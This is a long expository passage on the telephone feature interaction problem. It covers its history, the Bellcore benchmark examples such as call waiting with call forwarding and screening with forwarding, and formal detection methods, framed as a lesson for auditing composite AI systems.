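# The telephone feature interaction problem and what it implies for auditing AI systems built from many parts

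## Telephone features and the recognition of the problem

The feature interaction problem arises in software engineering when features that each work correctly alone change one another's behaviour in the same system. Testing every feature separately therefore does not show how the whole system will behave. The name comes from telephone engineering, where a feature is an optional addition to plain telephone service, such as call forwarding or call waiting. (Machine-learning researchers use "feature" to mean an input variable.) Telephone engineers worked on the problem from the 1980s onwards and left a long record of it. That record may also be relevant to AI systems, since developers now assemble many of them from a model, instructions, tools and filters that different people build and test separately.

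### From relays to programs

Before the 1960s, telephone exchanges ran on electromechanical relays, and adding a service meant modifying the equipment. That changed with "stored program control", under which a computer program runs the switch and engineers can add a service by extending the program (Redmond and Wade, *Just IN*, 2001). AT&T put its first electronic central office switch, the No. 1 ESS, into service at Succasunna, New Jersey, on May 30, 1965, as McSorley and Freeman recount in the company's own history. A year earlier, in *No. 1 ESS System Organization and Objectives* (1964), Bell Labs had described the machine as flexible enough to take on future services at relatively low cost. Call waiting, call forwarding, three-way calling and speed calling later reached households and businesses as Custom Calling Services, and call waiting was the most popular, according to the Bell Labs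 paper *1A Voice Storage System* (1982).

All of these features build on the basic call, the plain service that connects two telephones. Braithwaite and Atlee (1994), in *Towards Automated Detection of Feature Interactions*, represent it as two state machines, one for each end, in which events move the call from one state to the next. On the caller's side, the call starts in an idle state. The switch then collects the digits, analyses them, selects a route and alerts the other party, and the call becomes active when somebody answers. On the receiving side, the switch looks for a free line, presents the call and rings the telephone, and this side also becomes active when somebody answers. If the switch finds no free line, the caller hears the busy tone.

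A feature changes what happens at some point in a call. Braithwaite and Atlee model features as additional state machines stacked on top of the basic call. A message from the outside world enters at the top of the stack and travels down. Each layer can pass the message on unaltered, or consume it and act, in which case it may also send something different to the layer below. Call waiting, for example, does nothing until a message arrives that the subscriber's line is busy.

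The AT&T researcher Zave (1999), in *FAQ Sheet on Feature Interaction*, puts the resulting shape of telephone software into a formula:

B + F1 + F2 + F3 + ...

B is the base description, each F is a feature, and the plus sign stands for "some feature-composition operation", meaning whatever rule or habit joins the pieces. This structure suited the business because customers could subscribe to the features they needed and switch many of them on and off themselves, and a telephone company could sell another feature without rewriting B. It also suited the developers. Calder, Kolberg and colleagues (2002), in *Feature interaction*, report that developers usually add features one at a time, at different stages of a system's life and often in different teams, and test each one in isolation or with one particular service. Such a test covers B + F1 or B + F2, but not B + F1 + F2, so it doesn't show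 how the two features behave together.

### Two features and one busy line

Calder and colleagues open with a simple example. Suppose that Ana subscribes to both call waiting and call forwarding when busy, and has set the switch to send forwarded calls to a colleague's number. A first call arrives while her line is free. She answers, and neither feature is triggered. While she is talking, a second call arrives.

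With the basic call alone, the second caller would hear the busy tone. With call waiting alone, that caller would hear ringing, and Ana would hear a short tone over her conversation. Briefly pressing the switch-hook, which engineers call a "flash", would then put the first caller on hold and connect her to the second. With call forwarding when busy alone, the second call would go straight to her colleague, and Ana would hear no tone.

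Ana has both features, and a call that arrives while she is busy triggers both. If the switch forwards the call, she never gets the call-waiting tone. If it sounds the tone and holds the call at her line, it fails to forward the call as call forwarding requires. Calder and colleagues conclude that either outcome defeats one of the features and disappoints the subscriber. A designer could invent a compromise, such as sounding the tone for ten seconds and forwarding the call if Ana ignores it. But somebody has to think of this third behaviour and write it, because neither feature's description contains it.

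Each feature in this example does what its description requires and would have passed a test on an otherwise plain line. In the layered model of Braithwaite and Atlee, call waiting responds to the busy condition by consuming the message that reports it, so a forwarding feature lower in the stack would not receive that message. If forwarding is higher in the stack, the result can reverse. What happens to Ana's second call therefore depends on the order of the stack, which neither feature's description specifies.

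### What the terms mean

A feature interaction occurs when one feature changes what another does when both are present. Griffeth (1996), in *Making a Simple Interface Complex*, gives nearly that definition, and Zave's is close. A formal definition is harder because it depends on the language used to describe the features and the rule for combining them. Some authors, including Braithwaite and Atlee, also distinguish a "service", which works by itself as plain telephony does, from a "feature", which cannot. The distinction matters little here, so this report uses "feature" for both.

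The definition's neutrality matters more. People often use "interaction" to mean a fault, and Reiff-Marganiec (2002), in *Runtime Resolution of Feature Interactions in Evolving Telecommunications Systems*, quotes an influential 1994 definition that covers only interference with a feature's desired operation. Zave objects to this habit and insists that some interactions are helpful. Her example uses Ana's situation. A system has several "busy treatments", each consisting of an action, a condition under which it applies and a priority. Of the treatments whose conditions hold, only the one with the highest priority acts. Suppose two of these treatments, B1 and B2, have conditions E1 and E2, and B2 has the higher priority. Whenever both conditions hold, B2 acts and B1 does not, although B1 should act according to its own description. The designers intended this interaction, and it makes the system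 easy to extend. Without the priority rule, anyone who added B2 would have to change B1's condition from E1 to "E1 and not E2", and make the same change to every other busy treatment of lower priority.

Not every interaction is a fault, so somebody has to sort the good ones from the bad. Zave admits that the boundary is often subjective. Ana may prefer call waiting because she likes to know who is calling, while a doctor's receptionist with the same two features may want any call that arrives during another to go to a colleague at once.

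Engineers can detect, resolve or avoid unwanted interactions, a division that Cameron and Velthuijsen made in *Feature interactions in telecommunications systems* (1993) and that has remained in use. Detection means finding an interaction, such as noticing in Ana's case that two features respond to the same busy signal with incompatible actions. Resolution means deciding what happens when it occurs, for instance that call waiting goes first and forwarding takes over only if another caller is already waiting. Avoidance means designing the system so that the interaction cannot occur, and the bluntest way to do that is to refuse to sell both features to the same customer. Cameron and Velthuijsen found that all the approaches they reviewed were partial.

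A second division is by timing. Calder and colleagues call a method off-line (design-time) if engineers apply it while designing features, and on-line (run-time) if it works while the features are running. An engineer who finds a clash at design time can redesign the feature, but at run time the software has to resolve a clash immediately because a caller is on the line.

Resolving an interaction can also inconvenience the subscriber. Griffeth describes this with call waiting and three-way calling, which both rely on the flash, a press of the switch-hook during a call. A flash could mean "give me a dial tone for a new call" or "switch me to the waiting caller". The network software usually resolved the ambiguity by temporarily deactivating one of the two features, so customers had to learn, as an arbitrary rule, that a feature they were paying for would sometimes be unavailable.

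### When engineers recognised it

Sources differ on when feature interaction was recognized as an important problem in telecommunications. *About Feature Interaction*, an overview on Zave's website, puts it in the early 1980s. Reiff-Marganiec puts it "towards the end of the 1980s" and credits Bowen and colleagues with introducing the notion at a conference on telecommunications software in 1989.

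The two dates are compatible if they describe different things. Zave cites no document for hers, which seems to come from her own knowledge of the industry as a practitioner. Reiff-Marganiec is dating the literature, and his date fits what was in print. In December 1988 Homayoon and Singh published an article, cited by Redmond and Wade, on methods of handling interactions between new network services and the services already embedded in switches. A Bell Labs paper, *Service Interaction Strategies for the Intelligent Network* (1989), treats working out how a new feature should interact with existing ones as established routine. It describes this as a significant task that engineers who understand the new feature well can do systematically, one existing feature at a time.

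The example in that paper shows how much such a check required. Automatic callback lets a caller who reaches a busy line ask the switch to set up the call later. Under the paper's rule, a caller cannot invoke it when the busy party has call waiting, unless another caller is already waiting there. This is presumably because a subscriber with call waiting can still take a second call, and so is not "busy" in the sense that automatic callback needs. An engineer had to notice that call waiting had changed the meaning of "busy", on which automatic callback relied.

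Reiff-Marganiec also explains why people could live with the problem for years before anyone researched it. There were few features, and the company that made the switch usually made the features too. Experienced designers knew the code, spotted the clashes and settled them by hand. Griffeth, who worked at Bellcore, the research and standards company of the regional telephone operators, reports that Bellcore specified the required interactions among features that dated from before AT&T's divestiture, the 1984 break-up of the national telephone monopoly. This shows that the old features needed such rules, though it doesn't prove when anyone first wrote them down.

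Working engineers already knew about the problem when a research field formed around it in the 1990s. The first international workshop on feature interactions met in 1992, and the series continued at regular intervals. In March 1993 a mainly Bellcore group published a collection of example interactions for testing proposed solutions, and by August of that year, Griffeth and a colleague, Lin, had edited issues of two IEEE magazines on the subject.

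### Why the Intelligent Network made it urgent

By then, telephone companies wanted to obtain their features in a different way. Redmond and Wade describe operators who depended entirely on their switch manufacturers for new features and sometimes competed with them. For example, an operator might want to sell businesses a "virtual" private exchange, run from the public network, while the manufacturer that would have to program it was selling real private exchanges to the same customers.

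Operators responded with the Intelligent Network, a plan to move the logic of new services out of the switch. Several of the regional Bell companies worked on it with Bellcore. A first architecture appeared in 1985 and a more ambitious one in late 1986, which proved too risky to build in the time available. An industry forum that began work in early 1989 produced the standards for an Advanced Intelligent Network in 1990. The design used a standard model of the basic call, with fixed points at which the switch could pause normal processing. When a call reached one of these points and met a condition in the switch's table of triggers, the switch paused and sent a query to a separate computer, the service control point. That computer either ran the service itself or returned instructions for the switch to carry out. An operator could now write a service once, install it centrally and offer it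 across a whole region without waiting for switch upgrades.

This removed most of the conditions under which hand-checking had worked. Some features now ran in the old switch software and others on the new computers, and different organisations wrote them. Braithwaite and Atlee remark that third-party developers were unlikely to know the base system and its existing features in detail. Reiff-Marganiec argues that in a market of many vendors nobody can resolve every interaction at design time. Competitors keep their source code and documentation secret, and an operator may first meet a new feature when it is already running.

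The old method also scaled poorly. Griffeth examined eight common features, including call waiting, three-way calling and the emergency number 911. Of their 28 pairs, 20 had specified interactions, with 37 interactions in all. This count includes only interactions that somebody had already found and written down, and it does not separate the harmful from the intended. Braithwaite and Atlee write of thousands of features across telecommunication systems. Since n features make n(n − 1)/2 pairs, a thousand features make 499,500 pairs, not counting combinations of three or more.

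*A feature-interaction benchmark for IN and beyond* (Cameron, Griffeth and colleagues, 1993), the Bellcore group's collection of examples, called feature interaction a major roadblock to the Intelligent Network's aim of bringing in new features faster from many competing suppliers. Five years later, *The feature and service interaction problem in telecommunications systems* (Keck and Kuehn, 1998) reported that the industry still considered it a major obstacle to new services. These are judgements by people who worked on the problem, without measurements of how long it delayed services or how many it prevented. In their history of the architecture, Redmond and Wade list feature interactions as only one of the reasons why the operators' new tools for creating services had limited success, along with restrictive signalling protocols and the fact that the tools were proprietary.

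An auditor who had to vouch for one of these networks would probably have begun with the features, because they had names, owners, descriptions and test results, and many were short enough to explain to a customer in a few sentences. Secrecy between vendors made the descriptions difficult to get. Even if the auditor could have obtained every description, interaction would still have been, as Zave puts it, "implicit in feature composition and therefore difficult to understand". Ana's two features are easy to read, but neither describes what happens to her second call. This raises the question of how much an auditor can learn about what a system will do by reading and understanding every rule in it.

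## Recorded cases of features interfering

Engineers began to answer this question by collecting cases. The best-known collection is the Bellcore benchmark of Cameron and colleagues, who sorted its examples by cause because they thought interactions with the same cause may have the same solution. Zave later published her own list, with copyright dates of 1999 and 2004. It also covers internet telephony and email, and includes some interactions that users want.

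### The Bellcore benchmark

The benchmark contains 22 numbered examples. Au and Atlee (1997), in *Evaluation of a State-Based Model of Feature Interactions*, count 23 interactions because they split the second example in two. They count 19 features and six services in the examples, including plain telephone service, voice mail and billing. They used the 23-page version from a 1994 workshop volume rather than the six-page magazine article of 1993.

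The Bellcore group classified the examples by the number of users and network components involved, as well as by cause. Au and Atlee give the grouping:

| What the interaction involves | Number of examples | One of them |
|---|---|---|
| One user, one network component | 5 | Call waiting with three-way calling |
| One user, several components | 3 | Credit-card calling with voice mail |
| Several users, one component | 2 | Call waiting on a line that two subscribers share |
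| Several users, several components | 8 | Call waiting at both ends of a call |
| A customer's feature and a system function | 4 | Hotel billing that starts after a fixed time |

At least ten of the 22 examples need more than one user, and at least eleven span more than one component. An engineer who examined one subscriber's features on one switch could expect to find only the five in the top row.

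Bredereke (2004) lists the benchmark's three groups of causes in *On Feature Orientation and on Requirements Encapsulation Using Families of Requirements*. One is violated assumptions, where a designer assumes something about names, available data, administrative boundaries, control of the call or the signalling protocol, and another feature makes it untrue. This can happen in Example 10, where call waiting belongs to a telephone number, but the switch decides whether that number is busy by looking at the line. If two people register their personal numbers on one line and only one has call waiting, a call for that person could send a tone into the other's conversation.

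Another group of causes comes from limits on the network's support for features. A telephone can send only a few signals, and the network's components can exchange only some kinds of information. The remaining causes arise in any system that divides work among several machines: competition for a resource, features with separate settings for each person, badly timed events, features whose parts run in different places, and operations that can be interrupted halfway.

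Zave names eight common causes, and several of them, such as conflict over a shared resource, match causes on the Bellcore group's list. She also includes a cause missing from that list: people on a call may have conflicting goals and use their features to pursue them. When she wrote, telephone companies were moving calls onto the internet. She thought the new technology would relieve only one of her eight causes, the overloading of signals, although some people expected the whole problem to disappear with the old network.

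Neither collection is a sample of what went wrong on real networks. Bredereke's *On Preventing Telephony Feature Interactions which are Shared-Control Mode Confusions* describes the benchmark as the work of industry practitioners who wanted to represent a broad range of undesired interactions. A collection chosen for breadth includes rare causes and doesn't repeat common ones in proportion to their frequency, so the numbers in the table don't measure how often telephone users met each kind of failure. Most of the examples Bredereke quotes are hypothetical and start with "suppose". They show that the features' rules lead to a bad result, but not that it happened to a customer. There are also first-hand reports for a few of the causes.

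### Signals with more than one meaning

The benchmark's second example concerns the flash, a brief press of the switch-hook. Suppose Ana has call waiting and three-way calling, and is talking to a friend. Somebody else calls her, and the switch activates call waiting. Before she hears the tone, Ana flashes to add her sister to the call. The switch could treat this flash as the start of a three-way call or as an answer to the waiting caller.

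Bredereke proposes a precedence rule that gives the flash to call waiting once an incoming call has activated that feature. Both features then work most of the time. But Ana, who expected a dial tone, would be connected to the new caller instead. To be safe, she would have to listen for the dial tone after every flash before doing anything else.

Griffeth lists two further uses of the flash: adding a party to the present call and dropping the party who joined last.

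In an online message titled *Call Waiting/Three Way Together*, AT&T engineer Varney (1994) wrote that the company's programmers spent about five years in the early 1970s making call waiting and three-way calling work together on one family of switches. In the resulting version, a subscriber who heard the call-waiting tone during a three-way call could briefly press the hook switch to reach the new caller. The other two people stayed connected at the subscriber's expense, and the subscriber could return to them by pressing the switch again.

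If the new caller hung up before being answered, the subscriber had no way of knowing, and the switch still treated the next flash as an attempt to reach that caller. The attempt failed, and the subscriber had to flash again to drop the last party added to the three-way call, which normally takes one flash. A subscriber who did reach the new caller could not drop the last party added until the new caller had gone.

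Bellcore later specified a simpler rule for switches in general. Anyone else who calls hears the busy tone from the flash that starts the second leg of a three-way call until the flash that ends it. Varney considers this much easier to explain to customers and to new manufacturers. The subscriber whose message he was answering disliked the rule because they had ordered call waiting specifically to avoid losing calls. The American operator CenturyLink still included the restriction on its help page, *Call Waiting, Call Transfer, 3-Way Calling, Custom Ring*, in July 2026.

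The "#" key caused a similar clash between services run by different companies. Credit-card calling services let a customer press "#" to make another call without hanging up and entering the card details again. Some voice-mail services required the same key before the mailbox number. In the benchmark's example 7, a customer uses a credit card to call a familiar voice-mail service and presses "#" without waiting for the greeting. If the card service is still interpreting the keys, it takes the "#" as a request for another call. The customer can't hear when it starts passing the keys through to voice mail.

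Bredereke ran into this clash between a Bell Canada calling card and the Meridian voice-mail system at his workplace. Bell Canada solved it by requiring customers to hold "#" for at least two seconds to end a call, which left the short press free for voice mail. This required no change to the other company's voice-mail system, but someone had to know about the clash first.

Signals from the network to the user can be just as ambiguous. Griffeth was surprised to realise that her telephone rang for three different reasons: somebody was calling, a call was still on hold after she had hung up, or a line she had asked the switch to monitor had become free. A feature that returns the last call makes sense only after the first kind of ring. Held calls were a common reason in her household. Someone would listen to voice mail and hang up so briefly that the switch registered a flash and put the voice-mail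 system on hold. After that person made another call and hung up properly, the telephone rang, and whoever answered heard the voice-mail menu.

Bredereke treats such cases as "mode confusions", a term from research on aircraft cockpits and other automated systems. A mode confusion occurs when a system doesn't behave as the user's mental model of it predicts. He finds twelve of them in eight of the benchmark's 22 examples. In seven, the user misunderstands or doesn't know how the system behaves. In four, the user knows about a feature but ignores it because it seems irrelevant to the task, as the voice-mail customer does with the calling card. The last involves a hotel that starts charging for a call after a fixed time. The guest may not realise that charging has begun, because their sense of the call's length may differ slightly from the system's measurement. These counts are based on Bredereke's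 interpretation of written examples, and he did not observe telephone users.

### Calls and messages that arrive indirectly

Some features fail because a call reaches them by a route their designers did not provide for. In one of Zave's examples, Bob forwards all his calls to Carol, who has switched on do-not-disturb. When Alice dials Bob's number, Carol's telephone rings, because the system does not apply do-not-disturb to forwarded calls. A tester who dialled Carol's number directly would find that do-not-disturb worked every time. Bob does not appear in Carol's settings, and she may not know that he is forwarding his calls to her.

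In a variant, the forwarding feature also replaces Alice's number with Bob's as the source of the call, because Bob is responsible for the second leg. If Carol has blocked calls from Alice, this one still gets through because it appears to come from Bob. If Carol misses the call and later uses call return, the system calls Bob's number, which forwards the call back to Carol.

Zave's email example is similar in structure but has a more serious result. Bob corresponds with Alice anonymously. She writes to an address at a remailer, a service that forwards her messages to Bob's real address without revealing it to her. Bob then goes on holiday and sets up an automatic reply. When Alice next writes, the remailer replaces the anonymous address with Bob's real one and delivers the message with her address still listed as the sender. The automatic reply therefore goes straight to Alice, showing Bob's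 real address, and she learns who he is.

Every message in this exchange reaches its destination, and neither feature reports an error. Bob chose both features himself, so the failure doesn't come from a conflict between users. He also cannot undo it, whereas a telephone subscriber whose call is misdirected can usually try again.

### Events that no longer mean what they did

A feature often waits for an event, such as an unanswered call, and a second feature can change what that event means. Call blocking, as Zave describes it, hides the refusal from the caller, who hears ringing although no telephone rings. Since nobody can answer, the call eventually counts as unanswered and activates the subscriber's voice mail, so the blocked caller can leave a message.

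Voice mail was presumably written for people who are out or don't reach the telephone in time. When call blocking is present, calls that the subscriber has deliberately blocked also count as unanswered. Call blocking could produce a distinct event to avoid this problem, but then voice mail and any other feature that responds to unanswered calls would have to handle that event correctly.

The example comes from a larger exercise in which Zave asks that a subscriber be able to switch five features on and off in any combination: voice mail, call blocking, selective call forwarding, parallel ringing (which rings several telephones at once) and quiet time (which asks callers whether their call is urgent). The features have 32 possible combinations, and voice mail can fail in several of them. It may act too soon, taking a call when the subscriber's telephone is busy although parallel ringing is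 still trying the other telephones. It may also be unavailable when selective forwarding has sent a call elsewhere and nobody has answered, because the forwarding disabled it. Making voice mail act sooner would reduce the second failure and probably increase the first.

### Two copies of the same feature

A feature can also interfere with a second copy of itself. Zave describes a feature named Call ASAP, which connects a subscriber to somebody whose line is busy as soon as both people are free. It checks that the other person's telephone is idle, checks the subscriber's own, calls the subscriber, then calls the other person and connects the two. If any step fails, it waits briefly and starts again.

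While Alice is on another call, she and Bob each activate Call ASAP to reach the other. When both telephones become free, both copies of the feature start calling at about the same time. Neither manages to call both people, because the other copy is competing for the same two telephones. Both copies wait for the same short time, try again and fail again. This can continue indefinitely, even though both telephones are idle between attempts. A random delay before each new attempt would probably end the deadlock, but a developer who tested only one copy would see no need for the delay.

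Au and Atlee explain that the benchmark's example 18 is similar. One person has asked the switch to call back when a busy line becomes free, and the person on that line uses another feature to return the last call. Each feature reaches a busy line. Here, though, the users choose whether to reactivate their features, so either can end the loop by not doing so.

Example 14 describes a different problem, which arises when both people in a conversation have call waiting. Ana is talking to Ben and puts him on hold to answer Carla. While he waits, Ben flashes to answer a call from Dev, which puts Ana on hold too. If Ana then flashes to return to Ben, she finds nobody there.

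Suppose instead that Ana is still talking to Carla when Ben hangs up on Dev. Ben has Ana on hold, so under his call waiting the switch should ring him back to reconnect them. But Ana also has Ben on hold, and he has just hung up, so under her call waiting the switch should release his line. The call waiting specification supports both outcomes, so an auditor could read it closely and still not know whether Ben's telephone will ring.

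The formula n(n − 1)/2 leaves out these cases. Pairing each feature with a copy of itself as well raises the total to n(n + 1)/2. For a thousand features this adds only a thousand pairs, but someone writing a test plan from a list of different features could easily forget all of them.

### When the right outcome depends on purpose

In the cases so far, most people would agree that something had gone wrong. Zave also gives an example in which the right outcome can differ even when the settings are the same. If Alice is forwarding her calls to Bob, and Bob is forwarding his to Carol, a call to Alice should go on to Carol in some situations but not in others.

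Whether a call forwarded from Alice to Bob should be forwarded again to Carol depends on why Alice and Bob are forwarding their calls. If Alice is on holiday and her secretary, Bob, is working in Carol's office for a while, Alice's calls should follow him there because he is handling them. If Bob is on holiday and Alice is temporarily working in his office, she may forward her calls to his telephone because she is sitting next to it. Her calls should then stop there, and only calls dialed to Bob himself should go on to Carol, who is his secretary.

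The switch holds the same two entries in both situations, so an auditor with a complete copy of its settings and a perfect understanding of its software still could not determine whether it had handled the call correctly. The auditor would also have to find out why Alice and Bob were forwarding their calls.

Zave (1995) argues in *Secrets of Call Forwarding* that analysing the human situations behind the features can settle which behaviour is desirable, even in cases that seem ambiguous. Zave's patent, assigned to AT&T, separates telephone numbers that stand for telephones from those that stand for subscribers, and gives each class its own features. Alice could then forward her calls either to Bob or to the telephone on his desk, and the switch would have the missing information. However, users would have to supply that information, and settings that predate the distinction would remain ambiguous.

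Some interactions are useful. Zave describes a physician with an address, in effect a telephone number, that he uses only for work. When he calls a patient from home, an identification feature shows this address instead of his home number. The patient misses the call and returns it after the physician has left home. Because the returned call goes to the work address, a feature named Find Me looks for the physician and connects the call wherever he is. The identification feature protects his privacy by itself, but the returned call reaches him only because the two features work together.

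Here, as with the returned call that went back to Carol, one feature changes the number a call seems to come from, and another feature later acts on the changed number. A tool that searched for this pattern would report both cases, and someone would still have to decide which one to prevent. In *Ideal Address Translation*, Zave attributes many kinds of interaction to such address changes and proposes rules for organising them that balance conflicting goals.

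People can also disagree about whether a particular interaction is a failure. Au and Atlee model the benchmark's example 16 with one feature that shows the caller's number to the person being called and another that lets callers hide it. Bredereke mentions the same pair when explaining that not all interactions are undesired. The blocking feature is meant to interfere with the other, and callers choose it for that reason, but a subscriber who wants to see who is calling may well consider the result a failure.

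In the benchmark's example 3, a sensible restriction causes harm. The 911 emergency service prevents callers from putting its operator on hold. Suppose Ana wants to connect a distressed friend to the operator by three-way calling. If she calls the friend first, she can put the friend on hold, dial 911 and join the calls. If she dials 911 first, she cannot put the operator on hold to call her friend, so she cannot set up the three-way call. Removing the restriction would help Ana but would also let other callers leave an emergency operator waiting. Assessing whether the interaction is harmful therefore requires considering more than one emergency.

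### What nobody wrote down

Manufacturers also recorded feature interactions. Cisco's *Network and Subscriber Feature Descriptions* (2011), a manual for one of the company's telephone switches, has a chapter on them. It covers which features take precedence and which inhibit others, and it treats special cases separately, such as do-not-disturb with call forwarding when busy. Like Griffeth's count, it can include only the interactions that somebody has found.

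Customers' complaints are an unreliable way to find other interactions, because customers can notice a problem but blame the wrong cause. Varney recalls several people who thought that their call waiting was broken. They picked up the telephone, heard the normal dial tone for no messages, and made a call without hearing a call-waiting tone. When they next picked up the telephone, they heard the dial tone for a waiting message. Somebody had called while they were dialling or waiting for an answer, when the switch blocks call waiting, so the call had gone straight to voice mail.

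In another of Zave's examples, a family sets up a conference call and adds a travel company so that everyone can help change their plans. The conference feature absorbs the tones from their keypads, so the company's automated menu never receives them. Zave notes that the family would probably have no idea what was wrong. If they complained at all, they might well complain to the travel company.

The collections cannot be used to estimate how often features interfered, because they include no count of such failures or of the calls on which they could have occurred. They also cannot be used to estimate what share of interactions were harmful, because the Bellcore group deliberately chose undesired interactions and Zave chose instructive ones.

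The benchmark's categories also come from telephony, and Shehata (2007) objects that they are very specific to it. The problem also occurs elsewhere. In *Where Are My Constraints and What Do They Constrain?*, Thüm (2026) describes an interaction on his Android phone in 2012. He had carefully tested a baby-monitor app and used it for months. The app worked without the internet by calling another telephone number. Skype had been on the same phone for years, but after it updated itself, the phone began showing a prompt to choose whether to make calls through Skype. With nobody there to respond, the baby monitor's call presumably could not go ahead. Thüm asks which of 3.5 million Android apps interact, where anyone should document the interactions, and whom to blame.

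## Theory: why correct features can combine incorrectly

Thüm's baby-monitor app worked for months, and most features in the Bellcore collection also work when no other feature is switched on. To find failures between features before customers do, researchers needed a definition of interaction that a person or a program could check. Under the usual definition, two features interact if the presence of one breaks something the other guarantees.

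### The definition

A property is a statement about a system's behaviour that is either true or false, such as "a blocked caller never reaches the subscriber". Suppose that feature F1 should have property p1 and feature F2 should have property p2. Calder and colleagues give a test that, with the basic call B written in, finds an interaction when all three of these lines are true:

B + F1 satisfies p1

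B + F2 satisfies p2

B + F1 + F2 does not satisfy "p1 and p2"

The first two lines mean that each feature is correct by itself. The third means that at least one guarantee no longer holds. Miller and Calder's *A generic approach for the automatic verification of featured, parameterised systems* uses a variant that checks one guarantee at a time. If p1 holds with F1 present, the check is whether it still holds after F2 is added. The result may be different for p2 when F1 is added, since F2 can break p1 without F1 breaking p2.

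The result also depends on the rule of composition that the plus sign stands for. Zave notes that under some rules, grouping the features differently produces a different system, so (B + F1) + F2 is not the same as B + (F1 + F2). Two features could therefore pass the test on one manufacturer's switch and fail it on another's.

Failing the test doesn't always mean that something is wrong. Zave's priority rule for busy treatments fails it by design, since the statement "B1 acts whenever its condition holds" becomes false when B2 takes precedence.

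### Call screening and call forwarding

The standard illustration, which Calder and colleagues also use, needs three people. Ana's line has originating call screening, a feature that stops outgoing calls to numbers on a list, and Carla's number is on the list. Ben has call forwarding when busy, and forwards to Carla. The two properties are:

p1: The switch never sets up a call from Ana to Carla.

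p2: Whenever somebody calls Ben while his line is busy, the switch sets up a call from that person to Carla.

With screening alone, Ana can dial Carla and the switch will refuse. If she dials Ben while he is talking, she hears the busy tone. She never reaches Carla, so p1 holds. With forwarding alone, anyone who dials Ben while he is talking goes through to Carla, so p2 holds. With both features present, a call from Ana to Ben can run as follows:

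1. Ana lifts the receiver and dials Ben's number.
2. The screening feature looks for Ben's number on Ana's list, doesn't find it, and lets the call proceed.
3. The call reaches Ben's line, which is busy.
4. The forwarding feature replaces Ben's number with Carla's as the destination.
5. The switch either sets up the call to Carla or does not.

If the switch sets up the call, p2 holds and p1 is false. If it checks the new destination against Ana's list and refuses, p1 holds and p2 is false. Giving Ana the busy tone or sending her to Ben's voice mail also makes p2 false, because neither sets up a call to Carla. These are the only options at step 5, so no programmer can build a switch that satisfies both p1 and p2 when Ana calls Ben while his line is busy.

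Calder and colleagues note that such interactions can be very hard to detect because the features may activate at different stages of a call and in different places. Here, the screening feature finishes at step 2, possibly on another switch, before forwarding begins.

One such example is enough to prove the main theoretical result, which is that every part can meet its own specification while the whole violates at least one of them. The proof rests on logic rather than data about telephones, so it doesn't show how often such failures happen. Ana and Ben could have these features for years without noticing a problem if she happened to call him only when he was free.

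Some interactions are easier to resolve than this one. For example, the two copies of Call ASAP have compatible goals, and a random delay would probably let both succeed. In the other case, Ana or Ben has to give up part of a property. The obvious option is to weaken p2 to "forward the call unless the caller's list forbids the new destination". That makes the two properties compatible, but Ben's feature then does less than originally described.

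### Three ways of searching

Researchers have turned the definition into methods of detection in three main ways, which differ in what the analyst writes down.

Some analysts write only properties. They express p1, p2 and the rules of the basic call as logical formulas, and a program checks whether all the formulas can be true together. If they can't, the features interact. In the screening example, p1 and p2 are consistent on their own, because both are true if Ana never calls Ben while he is busy. The contradiction appears only when the analyst adds the assumption that she does. In *Feature Interaction as a Satisfiability Problem*, Areces, Bouma and de Rijke (1999) put telephone features into a description logic, which is designed to describe categories and the relations between them. They proved that the time needed to detect an interaction this way grows at most exponentially with the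 size of the problem, though ordinary cases may take less.

A method that examines only properties will miss failures in how the features implement them. For example, the requirements for Alice's and Bob's copies of Call ASAP don't contradict each other. The failure comes from the order and timing of the steps, which the requirements don't cover.

Other analysts specify only behaviour. They describe the basic call and its features as state machines, then search the combined machine for behaviour that would be suspicious in any system. One example is deadlock, where no part can take its next step. Another is non-determinism, where the same event in the same state can lead to different next steps. Call waiting and call forwarding when busy produce non-determinism if each adds its own transition for the busy condition and neither has priority. Calder and colleagues think this approach may be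 better at finding interactions that nobody predicted, because the analyst doesn't have to guess which guarantee will break.

But a system can do the wrong thing without deadlock or ambiguity. If screening acts only when Ana dials, her forwarded call passes normally from state to state until Carla answers. The email that revealed Bob's address to Alice would show neither fault either. Each outcome is wrong because it defeats a purpose that appears nowhere in the state machines, so a search for general signs of trouble would miss both.

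The remaining approach uses both kinds of description and directly applies the test from the start of this section. The analyst models the features and the basic call as a machine, writes the properties separately, and checks whether the machine satisfies them. A program called a model checker can do this check by exploring every state the machine can reach. If a property fails, the program prints a sequence of events that leads to the failure.

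Calder and Miller (2002), in *Automatic verification of any number of concurrent, communicating processes*, used the model checker SPIN to check telephone features. One property they checked was that if Ben forwards all his calls to Carla and Ana rings Ben, the switch must attempt a call from Ana to Carla before Ana hangs up. The property held when Ben's forwarding was the only feature. When they added the same feature for Carla, forwarding her calls to Ana, SPIN found a run in which the switch forwarded Ana's call to Ana herself.

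The combined approach checks only the listed properties, so it misses failures that nobody thought to forbid. The search was often incomplete as well. Calder and colleagues list ten approaches that use both properties and behaviour, and credit only one with full model checking. Most of the others used simulation, random tests or a restricted search, and two had no automated reasoning. An incomplete search can find an interaction, but it can't rule out interactions in the part it skipped.

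*Detecting feature interactions with CÆSAR/ALDEBARAN* (Korver, 1997) analyses originating call screening together with abbreviated dialling, which lets a subscriber use a short code in place of a full number. Two researchers connected with the Dutch telephone company had already specified the example formally. Korver concluded that verification by exhaustive search goes further than simulation and testing, even for very small examples.

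*Detection of Feature Interactions in Intelligent Networks by Verification* (Bredereke, 1996) divides the methods slightly differently, by whether they compare two separate formal descriptions or look for general faults in one. Bredereke recommends using both, since each makes up for something the other lacks. He also improved the methods that need only one description. His first case study found the interactions he already knew about and two that he had overlooked, even though he had just specified the features in detail himself.

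### What a mechanical check can settle

None of these methods can recognise harm as such. In *Formal Criteria for Feature Interactions in Telecommunications Systems* (1995), Bredereke proposed criteria that a program can check. He described them as a necessary but less than sufficient condition for feature interaction, which means they are met wherever features interact, but also in places where there is no interaction. The program therefore flags every potentially critical spot, and a person analyses each one and adds their decisions to the formal description.

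If the program flags nothing, the analyst can set the features aside, at least for the behaviour that the description includes. A flag means only that the analyst should look further. Bredereke discusses which aspects of the problem a formal definition can capture. Some of the recorded cases look impossible to capture this way. A program could flag every call that Alice forwards to Bob and Bob forwards to Carol, but deciding which ones should go on to Carol requires knowing why Alice and Bob are forwarding their calls.

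### Why old guarantees do not carry forward

Suppose engineers have proved a hundred properties of a telephone system and now want to add a feature. They want to prove the new feature's properties and keep the old results. This would be sound if additions were monotonic, meaning that whatever was true before an addition is still true after it. Ordinary logic is monotonic, because a conclusion that follows from some premises still follows from those premises plus another.

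Telephone features mostly don't. In the basic call, this statement is true:

g: A caller who reaches a busy line hears the busy tone.

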